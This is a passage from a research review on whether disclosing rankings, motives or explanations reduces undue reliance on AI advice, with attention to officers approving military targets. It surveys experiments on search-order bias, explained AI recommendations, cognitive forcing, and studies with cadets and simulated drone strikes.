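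The sign explained the purpose of the arrangement without mentioning that anyone had moved the fruit, and nobody checked whether customers read it. The placement also may not have caused the increase in fruit sales. Customers made 20,921 transactions in the first week with fruit by the till, compared with 14,698 in the normal week. Confectionery sales didn't rise, which suggests that extra customers don't fully explain the increase. But fruit also sold better relative to confectionery in the four weeks after the researchers moved it back behind the counter. Either customers had formed a habit or something else had changed, such as the season.

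### Alerts about a biased ranking

Disclosure made a clear difference in an experiment on search results. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) asked 3,600 people, mostly Americans, whom they would support in Britain's 2015 election, David Cameron or Ed Miliband. The participants then had up to 15 minutes to research the two men on an imitation search engine, and stated their preference again. Everyone had access to the same 30 web pages, but the order varied. One group saw the 15 pages favouring Cameron first, another saw the pages favouring Miliband first, and a neutral group saw pages for the two men alternately.

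A third of the participants received no alert. Another third saw a banner naming the candidate whom the ranking favoured. The rest saw the banner and a label beside each result showing which candidate that page supported. Among participants shown a biased ranking, for every 100 who supported the favoured candidate before searching, 139 supported that candidate afterwards with no alert, 122 with the banner, and 114 with the banner and labels.

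If a balanced list would have left the number at 100, the retained effect was 0.57 with the banner and 0.35 with the banner and labels together. An 11-point preference scale gives a measure that doesn't need that assumption. The gap on that scale between the groups with opposite rankings was 2.71 without an alert, 1.70 with the banner and 0.75 with the banner and labels, so the retained effects were 0.63 and 0.28. The banner therefore removed roughly 40% of the effect, and the banner and labels together removed about two-thirds.

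The labels also changed what people read. The results switched from supporting one candidate to supporting the other at the sixteenth result, and people who saw the labels spent much more time on the pages from that point on. The banner alone did not reliably change which pages people opened or how long they spent on them. It probably led people to discount what they had read, while the labels helped them find pages supporting the other candidate. Epstein and colleagues also attribute the labels' extra effect to deeper searching, but they did not test this by controlling how far people searched.

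The 14% shift is an average, so individual participants may not have corrected most of the way. More people moved away from the favoured candidate with the detailed alert than without an alert. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people who felt someone was trying to persuade them pushed back. If so, some participants overcorrected while others corrected too little or not at all, and neither error shows in the average.

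Noticing the bias without an alert does not seem to have been enough to prevent a shift in support. Among people who received no alert, 8.1% complained afterwards, in their own words, that the results were slanted. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 67.9% among those who complained, compared with 36.8% among everyone else. People who noticed the bias may have read more of the slanted pages, so noticing need not have caused the larger shift. Among people who saw the banner, those who mentioned bias shifted slightly less than the rest, but the difference could be due to chance.

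Epstein and colleagues found that only the alternating order prevented the effect completely, which is unsurprising because an alternating list favours neither candidate. They could alternate the pages because there were two sides and independent raters had already scored how strongly each page supported either one. A list of possible targets has no such sides, but a force could alternate the evidence for and against a single candidate, or give two approvers the same list in opposite orders and compare their decisions. Labels warning of bias would be harder to copy, since the force would need an independent assessment of where the ranking was wrong, and could use that assessment to correct the ranking instead.

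The experiment also measures more than the effect of order. Someone who reads ten pages praising Cameron gets ten reasons to support him, though the selection is one-sided. This resembles a targeting aid showing an approver the incriminating messages in a file before the innocent ones. The result applies less well to a list of separate candidates whose files are equally balanced.

### Disclosing a motive

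Many disclosures about rankings tell shoppers that sellers can pay for a higher place. The Dutch consumer regulator, ACM, studied a real platform that began to label paid results and found that the label barely affected what people bought. In separate experiments, ACM found that small changes in wording or layout could greatly improve people's understanding of such information, but clearer information did not seem to change what they intended to buy. Poor understanding therefore can't be the only reason people keep choosing paid results. They may not mind that a seller paid, provided the product suits them.

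Transparency can also make people more willing to follow a platform. The European Commission's *Behavioural study on transparency in online platforms* (2018) examined the disclosure of ranking criteria, seller information and checks on consumer reviews. Greater transparency increased people's trust in platforms and made them more likely to choose a product, according to *Transparency on online platforms increases buying probability among consumers*, an article from UOC, the Catalan university that led the research.

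People may discount advice too little even when the adviser's motive gives them a strong reason for suspicion. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they had seen only briefly. Each received advice from someone who had examined the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Advisers paid for high estimates suggested higher values, and they exaggerated even more when they knew the estimator would learn how they were paid. Estimators who learned of this incentive discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough to cancel the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were worse than those of people who had received no disclosure.

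The estimators knew that their adviser wanted a high figure, but not what the adviser would have suggested with an incentive to be honest. An approver is in a similar position after learning that a contractor earns more when the force uses the list heavily. The contractor may have set the cut-off too low, but the disclosure doesn't show by how much.

Disclosing a maker's interests won't cause its software to exaggerate, but the maker might redesign the software in response. Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr (2026) model this possibility mathematically in *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation*. An online platform earns more from one of two products and knows which suits the customer better. Some customers can look at both, while others have to buy whichever comes first. If customers don't know the algorithm, the platform does best by always showing the more profitable product first,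 so customers learn nothing from the order.

If customers understand the algorithm, the platform may choose a different one, because first place now carries information. When the profitable product has a moderate chance of being the better match, the platform ranks products so that first place is a sign of a good match, and customers benefit. When that chance is low, it makes first place a sign of a poor match to encourage people to search further. Customers who can't search further are then worse off than before, because they have to take a product that is probably wrong for them. An approver with time for only one file is in a similar position. The model assumes a profit-seeking designer, so it applies only where the maker of a targeting aid and the approver want different things. In that case, the force would need to check whether the ranking changed after the disclosure rule took effect.

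### What a person must know to correct a bias

A warning about the effect itself may not be enough either. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) studied anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have recently seen. In some of their experiments, people copied out irrelevant numbers and then estimated how many students at their university would develop cancer over the next 40 years. Those who had copied high numbers gave higher estimates, and warning people about the effect did not help them avoid it. People who knew more about the subject of a question were less susceptible.

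Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argued in 1994 that people can correct a biased judgement only if they are aware of the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response to adjust it. An approver who wants to correct for the order of a list would therefore have to know that the order affects their judgement, in which direction and how strongly, and what they would have thought without it.

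Epstein and colleagues note that psychologists have found advantages both for items at the beginning of a list and for items at the end. So an approver who hears only that "order can influence judgement" doesn't know whether to raise or lower their opinion of the candidate in fourth place.

The size of the position effect depends on the list. Position had a large effect on clicks at Expedia but no detectable effect on choices among six groceries. Either figure would be a poor guide to how much position affects an approver's decisions, which needs to be measured in people using the same targeting aid under similar time pressure.

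Even an accurate figure for the average effect of list order can fail to improve individual judgements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that first place adds two points out of ten to the ratings of half the approvers and nothing to the ratings of the other half. The average effect is one point. If every approver subtracts one point, the average rating becomes correct, but half the approvers are now one point too high, and the other half, who had been right, are one point too low. The average size of the error is still one point. The correction may still be worth making, because it removes the two-point errors.

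An approver who had rated the candidate before seeing the list would not need these averages, because they could compare that rating with the one they gave afterward.

### Rules, motives and effects

Treating all these experiments as evidence about "transparency" is risky because they disclosed different things. A disclosure can cover the rule used to arrange the options, the motive for arranging them that way, or the effect of the arrangement on the person choosing. Epstein and colleagues' alerts fall between disclosing a rule and disclosing an effect, because they showed which side the list favored but not how much it would influence the reader.

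| Experiment | What people learned | Kind of disclosure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food Standards Agency | Products run from most to least sustainable, to help sustainable choices | Rule and motive | No order effect with or without the message |
| Cheung and colleagues | The shop wants to help people choose healthily | Motive | Fruit sales stayed high |
| ACM, real platform | Sellers paid for some results | Motive | Purchases barely changed |
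| Edelman and Gilchrist | Clearer label for paid advertisements | Motive | About a quarter fewer clicks |
| Cain and colleagues | The adviser gains from a high estimate | Motive | More discounting, but too little |
| Epstein and colleagues | Which candidate the list, or each page, favours | Direction of the list's bias | Shift fell by about two-fifths or two-thirds |
| Wilson and colleagues | An irrelevant number can influence an estimate | Effect | The influence remained |

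A force that told approvers "the software ranks by confidence, importance and urgency" would be disclosing only the sorting rule. None of these experiments tested that kind of disclosure on a list whose order was known to influence people. The supermarket trial came closest, but the order had no effect there and most people missed the message.

Knowing the ranking rule helps an approver interpret a candidate's high position, but not see how strongly that position affects their own judgment. Epstein and colleagues' results suggest also giving the approver something to act on while reading. The screen could show the strongest evidence against approving each candidate, much as the labels in the search experiment pointed people to the other side's case.

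Another option is to let people change the rule and see the effect. In one exercise from *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), participants searched for "famous doctor" and could switch between keyword search and an AI ranking, filter the results, or have the system reorder them for fairness. They wrote down what they expected each control to do before using it, then compared that with the outcome. An approver could likewise predict the order of C and B without the urgency score, then switch the score off to check. But if the approver had already studied C first, the new order would not show what they would have thought had they started with B.

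## Experiments on explained AI recommendations

In experiments on AI advice, participants usually solve problems with known answers, and some of the advice they get is wrong. Researchers can therefore test whether explaining the recommendations makes people better at rejecting the bad ones. Most experiments on defaults and rankings can't test this.

### Counting wrong acceptances

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines overreliance as the percentage of an AI system's wrong recommendations that people accept. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, reports that agreement with wrong recommendations is also the usual measure of automation bias.

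Low overreliance alone doesn't show good judgement, since a person who rejects every recommendation has zero overreliance. Researchers also have to count how often people accept recommendations that are right. In the invented example below, an explanation makes people more willing to accept both right and wrong recommendations. A decision is correct if the person accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one.

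| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Correct decisions per 100, if 80 recommendations are right | Correct decisions per 100, if 50 are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 50% | 74 | 65 |
| Explanation | 90% | 70% | 78 | 60 |

The explanation raises overall accuracy with the better decision aid, even though people catch fewer mistakes, but lowers it with the worse aid. Overall accuracy also counts every error equally, although approving an attack on the wrong person is usually much worse than passing over a proper target.

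People who ignore advice will still sometimes agree with it. Someone who answers a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin accepts half of the wrong recommendations, so Vasconcelos and colleagues used a task with four possible answers, where a guess matches a wrong recommendation 25% of the time. Approving or rejecting a target is a yes-or-no question, so a test with approvers would need a group that judges the same candidate targets without advice, as a baseline for agreement.

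### A model with its weights on show

The closest civilian equivalent to showing an approver the weights is an experiment on flat prices. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 1,250 people to estimate the sale prices of New York flats, and gave most of them a model's prediction. The model was a weighted sum, like the score in the invented targeting example, and used either two or eight features of the flat. Some people saw its weights, including $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predicted price.

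Participants also had to guess each of the model's predictions before seeing it. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed best, so they had understood how the model worked. But on ordinary flats they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights, although everyone would have done better by copying the model.

The researchers then showed them an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms and didn't account for how odd the combination was. People who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, had the same result.

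Misunderstanding the model does not explain this well, because the people who could best predict its output were no better at catching its mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted participants from the flat itself. In another experiment with 800 people, they told some participants that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved estimates, and seeing the weights no longer made a detectable difference. A similar alert might help an approver if the software can recognise an unusual candidate.

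### Explanations that make people agree

Other experiments tested explanations of single recommendations instead of the whole model. Many early results seemed encouraging, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with explained advice. The software alone was right 87.0% of the time, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have seemed to help.

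Bansal and colleagues therefore chose problems on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who received advice saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer.

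On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate on their own, 89% accurate when they saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and 88% accurate when the AI also highlighted the words supporting its answer. Explanations did not reliably improve overall accuracy on any of the tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

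The exception was book reviews, where people who saw explanations corrected more of the AI's mistakes. Most of those mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. They may have caught the AI making obvious errors and stopped trusting it, but approvers seldom get such quick feedback.

Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, and experiments with them show much the same pattern. In a 308-person experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but found no evidence that they helped people tell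 right advice from wrong.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) instead measures "false trust", the share of wrong answers among those people judge correct. In the invented example with 80 right recommendations, false trust would rise from 14% (10 of 74) to 16% (14 of 86). In the paper's experiment, people judged more answers correct when they saw the model's step-by-step reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was lowest among people who saw points both for and against the answer.

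Making an explanation more persuasive doesn't seem to help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the participants who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with a neutral explanation and lower with explanations designed to persuade. A decision aid that wrote a compelling case for each target could therefore make approvers worse at their job, even if every fact it cited were true.

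### Deciding before seeing the advice

Researchers have also tried making people think before they accept a recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and explained its suggestion by listing the ingredients it had recognised and ranking four substitutes by flavour and carbohydrate content. In a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Participants could have caught this by comparing the list with the photograph.

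When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people who saw ordinary explanations accepted its choice 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. People with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time.

Buçinca and colleagues compared these explanations with three "cognitive forcing" designs, which required participants to choose before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. Across the three designs, overreliance fell to 48%, and people found the right ingredient 27% of the time. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points with ordinary explanations and by 22 points, about 54% as much, with forcing.

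The three designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first was the most effective. The 30-second wait may have helped where an extra minute did not help the tenants in Steffel and colleagues' study, because those tenants could already see the default.

Forcing did not improve overall accuracy (57% against 56% with ordinary explanations), which suggests that people also rejected more of the good advice. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions by 373 participants, in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations.

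Results are also mixed when people decide before seeing the AI's assessment. Romeo and Conti describe experiments by Agudo and colleagues in which people judging a defendant's guilt were more likely to agree with a wrong AI assessment if they saw it before forming their own. But in a study by Cabitza and colleagues, doctors who diagnosed first sometimes clung to their own opinion, and could become too ready to trust the AI after it agreed with them.

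A first judgement may not be fully independent, either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a pilot in which people priced each flat just before seeing the model's prediction for it. Those who knew the two-feature formula gave prices closer to the prediction they had not yet seen, probably because they had learned its weights from earlier flats. The full experiment avoided this by collecting all the first estimates before mentioning the model. An approver who has used the same targeting aid for months can no longer judge without that experience, so some candidates might have to go first to an officer who has not used it.

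Romeo and Conti also review an experiment by Cao and colleagues, in which AI advice had more influence on people who had less time to decide after seeing it. People who had longer to study the problem before seeing the advice relied more on their own judgement. If an approver has only three minutes, it may be better to spend more of them on the file before the score appears.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) combines independent human and AI judgements instead of showing people the AI's advice. The combination was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons. For expert dermatologists, adding explanations to AI advice did not improve accuracy, while the combination raised it by three percentage points. The combination did worse in some comparisons on fake hotel reviews, where people were little better than chance and so had almost nothing to contribute.

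### What it costs to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues think people often accept wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the effort. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

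The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest, 50-by-50 mazes, it reduced overreliance because following the path was much easier than solving the maze. A path written in words ("left, up, right") was hard to follow and worked no better than no explanation. In one version, the highlighting turned blue after the path crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.

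People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Suppose someone expects one suggestion in five to be wrong and can always find the right exit by checking. Checking then earns them an extra 10 cents per maze on average at the higher rate, but only a fifth of a cent at the lower one. The effect of the higher pay suggests that some people could have corrected the advice at the lower rate but did not bother.

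A sense of responsibility may not have the same effect as money. In a hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti review, people checked more carefully after learning that the AI could make mistakes, but emphasising their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls automation bias weak when people follow a machine without consulting easily available contrary evidence, and strong when they follow it despite knowing about that evidence. There was no sign of strong bias with the blue highlighting. But a path through a wall proves there was a mistake, while the evidence against a target is rarely conclusive. For example, an approver may learn that C's urgency value comes from a two-day-old report, but C may still be the best candidate.

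*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the recommendation, and that most tasks don't allow this easily. Explaining how the software arrived at a recommendation is different from giving the person a way to find out whether it is right. The formula for flat prices fully explained every prediction, but nobody could tell from the weights alone that a price was wrong. The highlighted path both explained the recommendation and let people check it, because a path to the exit also proves that the exit is correct.

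Checking can be hard even when all the reasoning is available. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) had trouble diagnosing errors in language models' reasoning because it was long, repetitive and badly organised, and some resorted to web searches or their own knowledge. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on incorrect answers when these came with sources or when the explanation contained inconsistencies. A targeting aid could provide sources by linking each value to the report behind it, which would make the inputs easier to check.

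### Whether the explanations were true

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what led the software to its output, and plausible if it convinces the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a plausible explanation can hide the factors that influenced a prediction. The explanations in the best-known experiments differed greatly in how faithful they were.

| Experiment | Source of the explanation | Was it faithful? | What it let people check |
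|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | The model's own formula | Yes | The arithmetic, but not whether the formula suited the flat |
| Bansal and colleagues, reviews | A separate program's estimate of which words mattered, or a researcher's choice of phrases | Approximately at best | Whether the highlighted words supported the answer |
| Bansal and colleagues, logic questions | Arguments prepared by the researchers | No | Whether the argument was sound |
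| Buçinca and colleagues | Ingredients and scores from a simulated AI | Yes, within the simulation | Whether the list matched the photograph |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | A path that the researchers generated to fit the answer | Only within the simulation | Whether the path crossed a wall |

The results for logic questions are therefore evidence about how people respond to an argument, but they provide little evidence about the effects of disclosing how software works. The flat-price experiments are better evidence about disclosure, and a faithful account of how the software worked did not help people catch mistakes in those experiments.

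Explanations that language models write about their own answers are harder to classify. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, they help predict how a model will behave. But about 7% of the explanations from leading models, and 15% of those from two small ones, led every predictor to the wrong conclusion. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on valid solutions to arithmetic problems. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the models' correct answers came with invalid working. This shows that a correct answer doesn't guarantee valid working, but it doesn't directly measure faithfulness, because the models may have reasoned well internally.

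Suppose a targeting aid puts C on the screen mainly because of its urgency, and a language model then writes that C closely resembles a known rocket launcher. The approver studies the images, agrees and approves. She has checked something relevant, but she doesn't know that an old report put C ahead of A. If she says she is satisfied with how the software ranks targets, she is endorsing logic it did not use. The explanation may have helped her judge C, but it did not disclose how the software ranked it.

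### Where explanations improved decisions

Some evidence is more encouraging. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). Its comparison of explained and unexplained AI advice covered 7,706 people and found that explanations improved performance slightly on average. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, and no type of explanation was clearly better than the others. The average can't show whether people rejected more wrong advice or just accepted more advice that was mostly right.

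Explanations seem to help most when they give people new information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed data from two earlier studies. All three kinds of explanation reliably helped people spot deceptive texts, but in Bansal and colleagues' data on reviews, the explanations contained little information that people weren't already using. For example, people can notice the word "awful" in a short beer review without highlighting. An approver might benefit from an explanation that leads her to an intercepted call she would have missed, but not from one that repeats what she has just read in the file.

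Medical research offers more support. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that 23 of the 34 studies that measured clinical decisions (68%) reported better diagnoses, and four found no significant change. In one study, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with example-based explanations. In another, it rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations, so much of the gain may be due to the advice itself.

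*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that explanations often increased clinicians' trust in very accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, as a good disclosure should. But the explanations also occasionally led clinicians to accept more wrong advice. Individual clinicians often could not tell which recommendations to trust, even when the group's overall level of trust was reasonable.

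Expertise only partly protects against wrong AI suggestions. Romeo and Conti describe a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was right to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced ones, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. In another study, heatmaps showing where the AI had found something improved radiologists' accuracy only when the AI was right.

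An explanation can expose a mistake. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* studied people without medical training who read radiology reports. In some cases where both they and the AI had been wrong, they switched to the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation. A small study of visual puzzles, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), found no such benefit. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 33.67% of the time both before and after they saw its explanation.

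The most relevant favourable result comes from *Knowing (Not) to Know*, which tested explanations of an AI's overall logic. In two experiments that rewarded performance, experts in a field could either make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of how the AI generally made its predictions became better at judging their own ability, so they delegated more often and more effectively. An approver can't delegate the approval to the software, but might use the same self-knowledge to decide which candidates to study most closely and which to refer to a specialist.

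## Experiments with military participants and military tasks

A few experiments come closer to an approver's situation than the studies of shoppers and online volunteers, because cadets or officers took part or because civilians did a task that resembled a military one.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In May 2025, Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares these cadets with 702 civilians who did the same task in an earlier survey across nine countries. All the civilians were 25 or younger and had attended university.

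After five practice rounds with feedback, each person classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then usually received an opinion from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. A message described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as still in testing.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
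| Changed their answer, adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (easier aircraft) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice (easier aircraft) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a tested adviser (8.5% against 4.6%), while testing made little difference to civilians. The absolute rates are less certain. In the paper's text, cadets changed 6.5% of their answers overall and civilians 11.6%, but the summary tables list 14% and 23%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The earlier survey also found 23% among its full sample of about 9,000 people, which supports the tables. The 8.5% and 4.6% belong to the lower set of figures, so they are a better guide to how the two messages compare than to how often cadets change their answers.

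The figures for wrong advice appear to be shares of all the easier aircraft on which an AI advised, including those where the AI was right. (With five easier aircraft per cadet and AI advice on four-ninths of them, there should be about 524 such cases, close to the 516 in the paper.) When the researchers looked only at wrong advice, they estimated with a statistical model that cadets were still about half as likely as civilians to follow it (8.3% versus 18.2%).

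The researchers also conclude that both groups were equally averse to correct advice, but their counts make this doubtful. About 258 of the cadets' 516 cases should have involved correct advice, and the researchers classed 229 cases as aversion. Cadets could hardly have disagreed with correct advice that often, since they got 77% of the practice aircraft right. The measure seems to include cases where people kept an answer that the AI had confirmed.

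### Why the cadets may have done better

Skill may be one reason the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians. During practice, the civilians did little better than chance at choosing between two answers, so they may have had little reason to stick with their own. But the cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, background in AI, trust in AI, age and sex.

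The researchers suggest that West Point's training helped, including its teaching about AI. Cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were more sceptical of it. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than humans, whereas civilians clearly leaned towards agreeing. Yet neither background in AI nor trust in it predicted who followed wrong advice. If training explains the difference, it may have worked through something the survey didn't measure, such as practice at making decisions under pressure. West Point may also select people who are harder to sway.

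The surveys were also three years apart. The civilians took part in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so "an AI algorithm" may have meant something different to them. The researchers argue that this matters little because recognising a wing shape doesn't depend on knowing about technology. Their argument is good for the task but weaker for how people regard the adviser.

Even if the cadets' advantage is real, it concerns advice on one aircraft at a time. Nobody ranked the aircraft, and the message covered the adviser's testing but not how the adviser reached its opinion.

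### What "extensively tested" leaves out

The cadets' response to the message shows that they understood and used it, so misunderstanding can't explain why they followed tested advisers more often. It doesn't show that they had become better at judging advice. The researchers had chosen at random whether each piece of advice was right, so the "extensively tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others. Cadets had no way of knowing this, and giving more weight to a credible description didn't make their decisions more accurate.

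A tested error rate would have been more useful. Suppose a cadet is right 77% of the time, the adviser is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the adviser will be right in 73% of cases, so the cadet should usually accept its answer. If the adviser is right only 60% of the time, it will be right in just 31% of disagreements, and the cadet should usually keep their own answer. "Extensively tested" could describe either adviser. An approver who hears only that specialists have tested a targeting aid therefore has a reason to trust it more, but cannot tell how much more.

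The larger civilian survey suggests that people also need some skill to use such a message. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, report that people with perfect practice scores changed their answers about 20% of the time for a tested AI and 16% for one still in testing. People with poor scores changed their answers more often, and about equally for both. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart will probably take whatever help is available, whether or not it comes with a recommendation. An officer who knows the kind of target well is more like the high scorers, while one seeing it for the first time may be closer to the low scorers.

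General knowledge of AI had a more complicated effect. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI changed their answers 20% of the time after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about a subject. That may be right, but the measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a higher rate is not necessarily worse.

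They also examined whether the changes were improvements. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the relevant changes made by those who knew least about AI were corrections, compared with nearly 70% for those who knew most. This is some evidence that general training can help people use advice, even when nobody explains the particular system. But a short course might move officers only as far as the peak, where they know enough to rely on AI but not to question it.

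### Random advice on simulated strikes

People followed advice much more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), which reports two experiments, one with 135 people from a university and one with 423 people online. Neither required military experience. Participants imagined controlling an armed drone, and the instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

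In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had. A robot gave its own opinion, which was random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. When it disagreed with them, they still reversed their answer 58.3% of the time in the university experiment and 67.3% of the time online. In those rounds, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% at the university and from 65.0% to 41.3% online, the latter below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants changed their decisions about whether to fire about as often as they changed their identifications.

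Every participant was warned that the robot could make mistakes. Without an unwarned group for comparison, we can't tell whether the warning reduced reliance, had no effect or made the robot seem more honest. The warning also contained little information, because any adviser can be wrong sometimes and participants never learned how often this one was.

Participants rated their initial confidence at only about 55 out of 100, and those who deferred to the robot had been less confident than those who did not. In the online experiment, participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves (3.78 against 2.85 on a five-point scale), although they had received no feedback on how well either performed. The more capable they thought the robot was compared with themselves, the more often they deferred to it. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that people trusted the robot's competence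 and weren't merely conforming.

So most of these people probably accepted the advice knowingly, but were mistaken about how good it was. This falls between the explanations for why influence persists after disclosure. Participants understood that the robot could be wrong and were free to overrule it, but they didn't know how accurate its advice was, which would have given them a reason to. An approver could likewise sincerely endorse a ranking while relying on an accuracy that nobody has measured.

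The university participants who reversed their answer were no more confident afterwards. Their average confidence was 48.9 before the robot disagreed and 48.4 when they gave their new answer. A record of approvals would not distinguish an officer who was convinced from one who merely deferred, so a force that wants to know the difference might also ask approvers to record their confidence.

The robot's appearance mattered little. Online participants reversed their answer 67.9% of the time for a robot with a human face and gestures, and 65.1% for a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box, which is much closer to what an approver would see.

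Participants were less willing to change their answer from ally to enemy than from enemy to ally. They seem to have needed more persuasion to change an answer in the direction of killing, as one would hope of an approver. But the robot strongly influenced both kinds of decision.

The results also suggest limits to making approvers assess a candidate before they see the software's recommendation. Participants in both the drone and aircraft experiments gave an answer first, and many drone participants then changed theirs. A first assessment can't protect a decision from the software's influence if the approver is unsure of the assessment and free to revise it. It does leave evidence of that influence, because a force could compare approvers' first and final answers and see whether the changes improved them.

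Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their memory task is nothing like real target identification. Participants had no file to reread and no colleague to ask. An approver with access to the evidence might defer to the aid less often, or might have too little time for that access to matter much.

### What officers say they trust

Officers' own views of AI are easier to collect than their decisions. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. These officers are closer than cadets to the people who approve targets. They read descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in each one. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects:

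- the platform, the purpose, the precision and the degree of autonomy;
- the numbers of civilians killed and soldiers saved, and the contribution to the mission;
- the regulation that applied and which other countries used the technology.

Transparency was not one of the nine, so the survey can't show whether officers would trust an AI more if they could see its reasoning, or whether they care less about this than about its accuracy.

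The study does show that participants want to know how well the technology works and how it affects people. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It fell to 0.47 when the technology caused the most civilian deaths. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% for strike systems without a human to hold accountable. Of the disclosures an approver might receive, the tested error rate comes closest to addressing these concerns.

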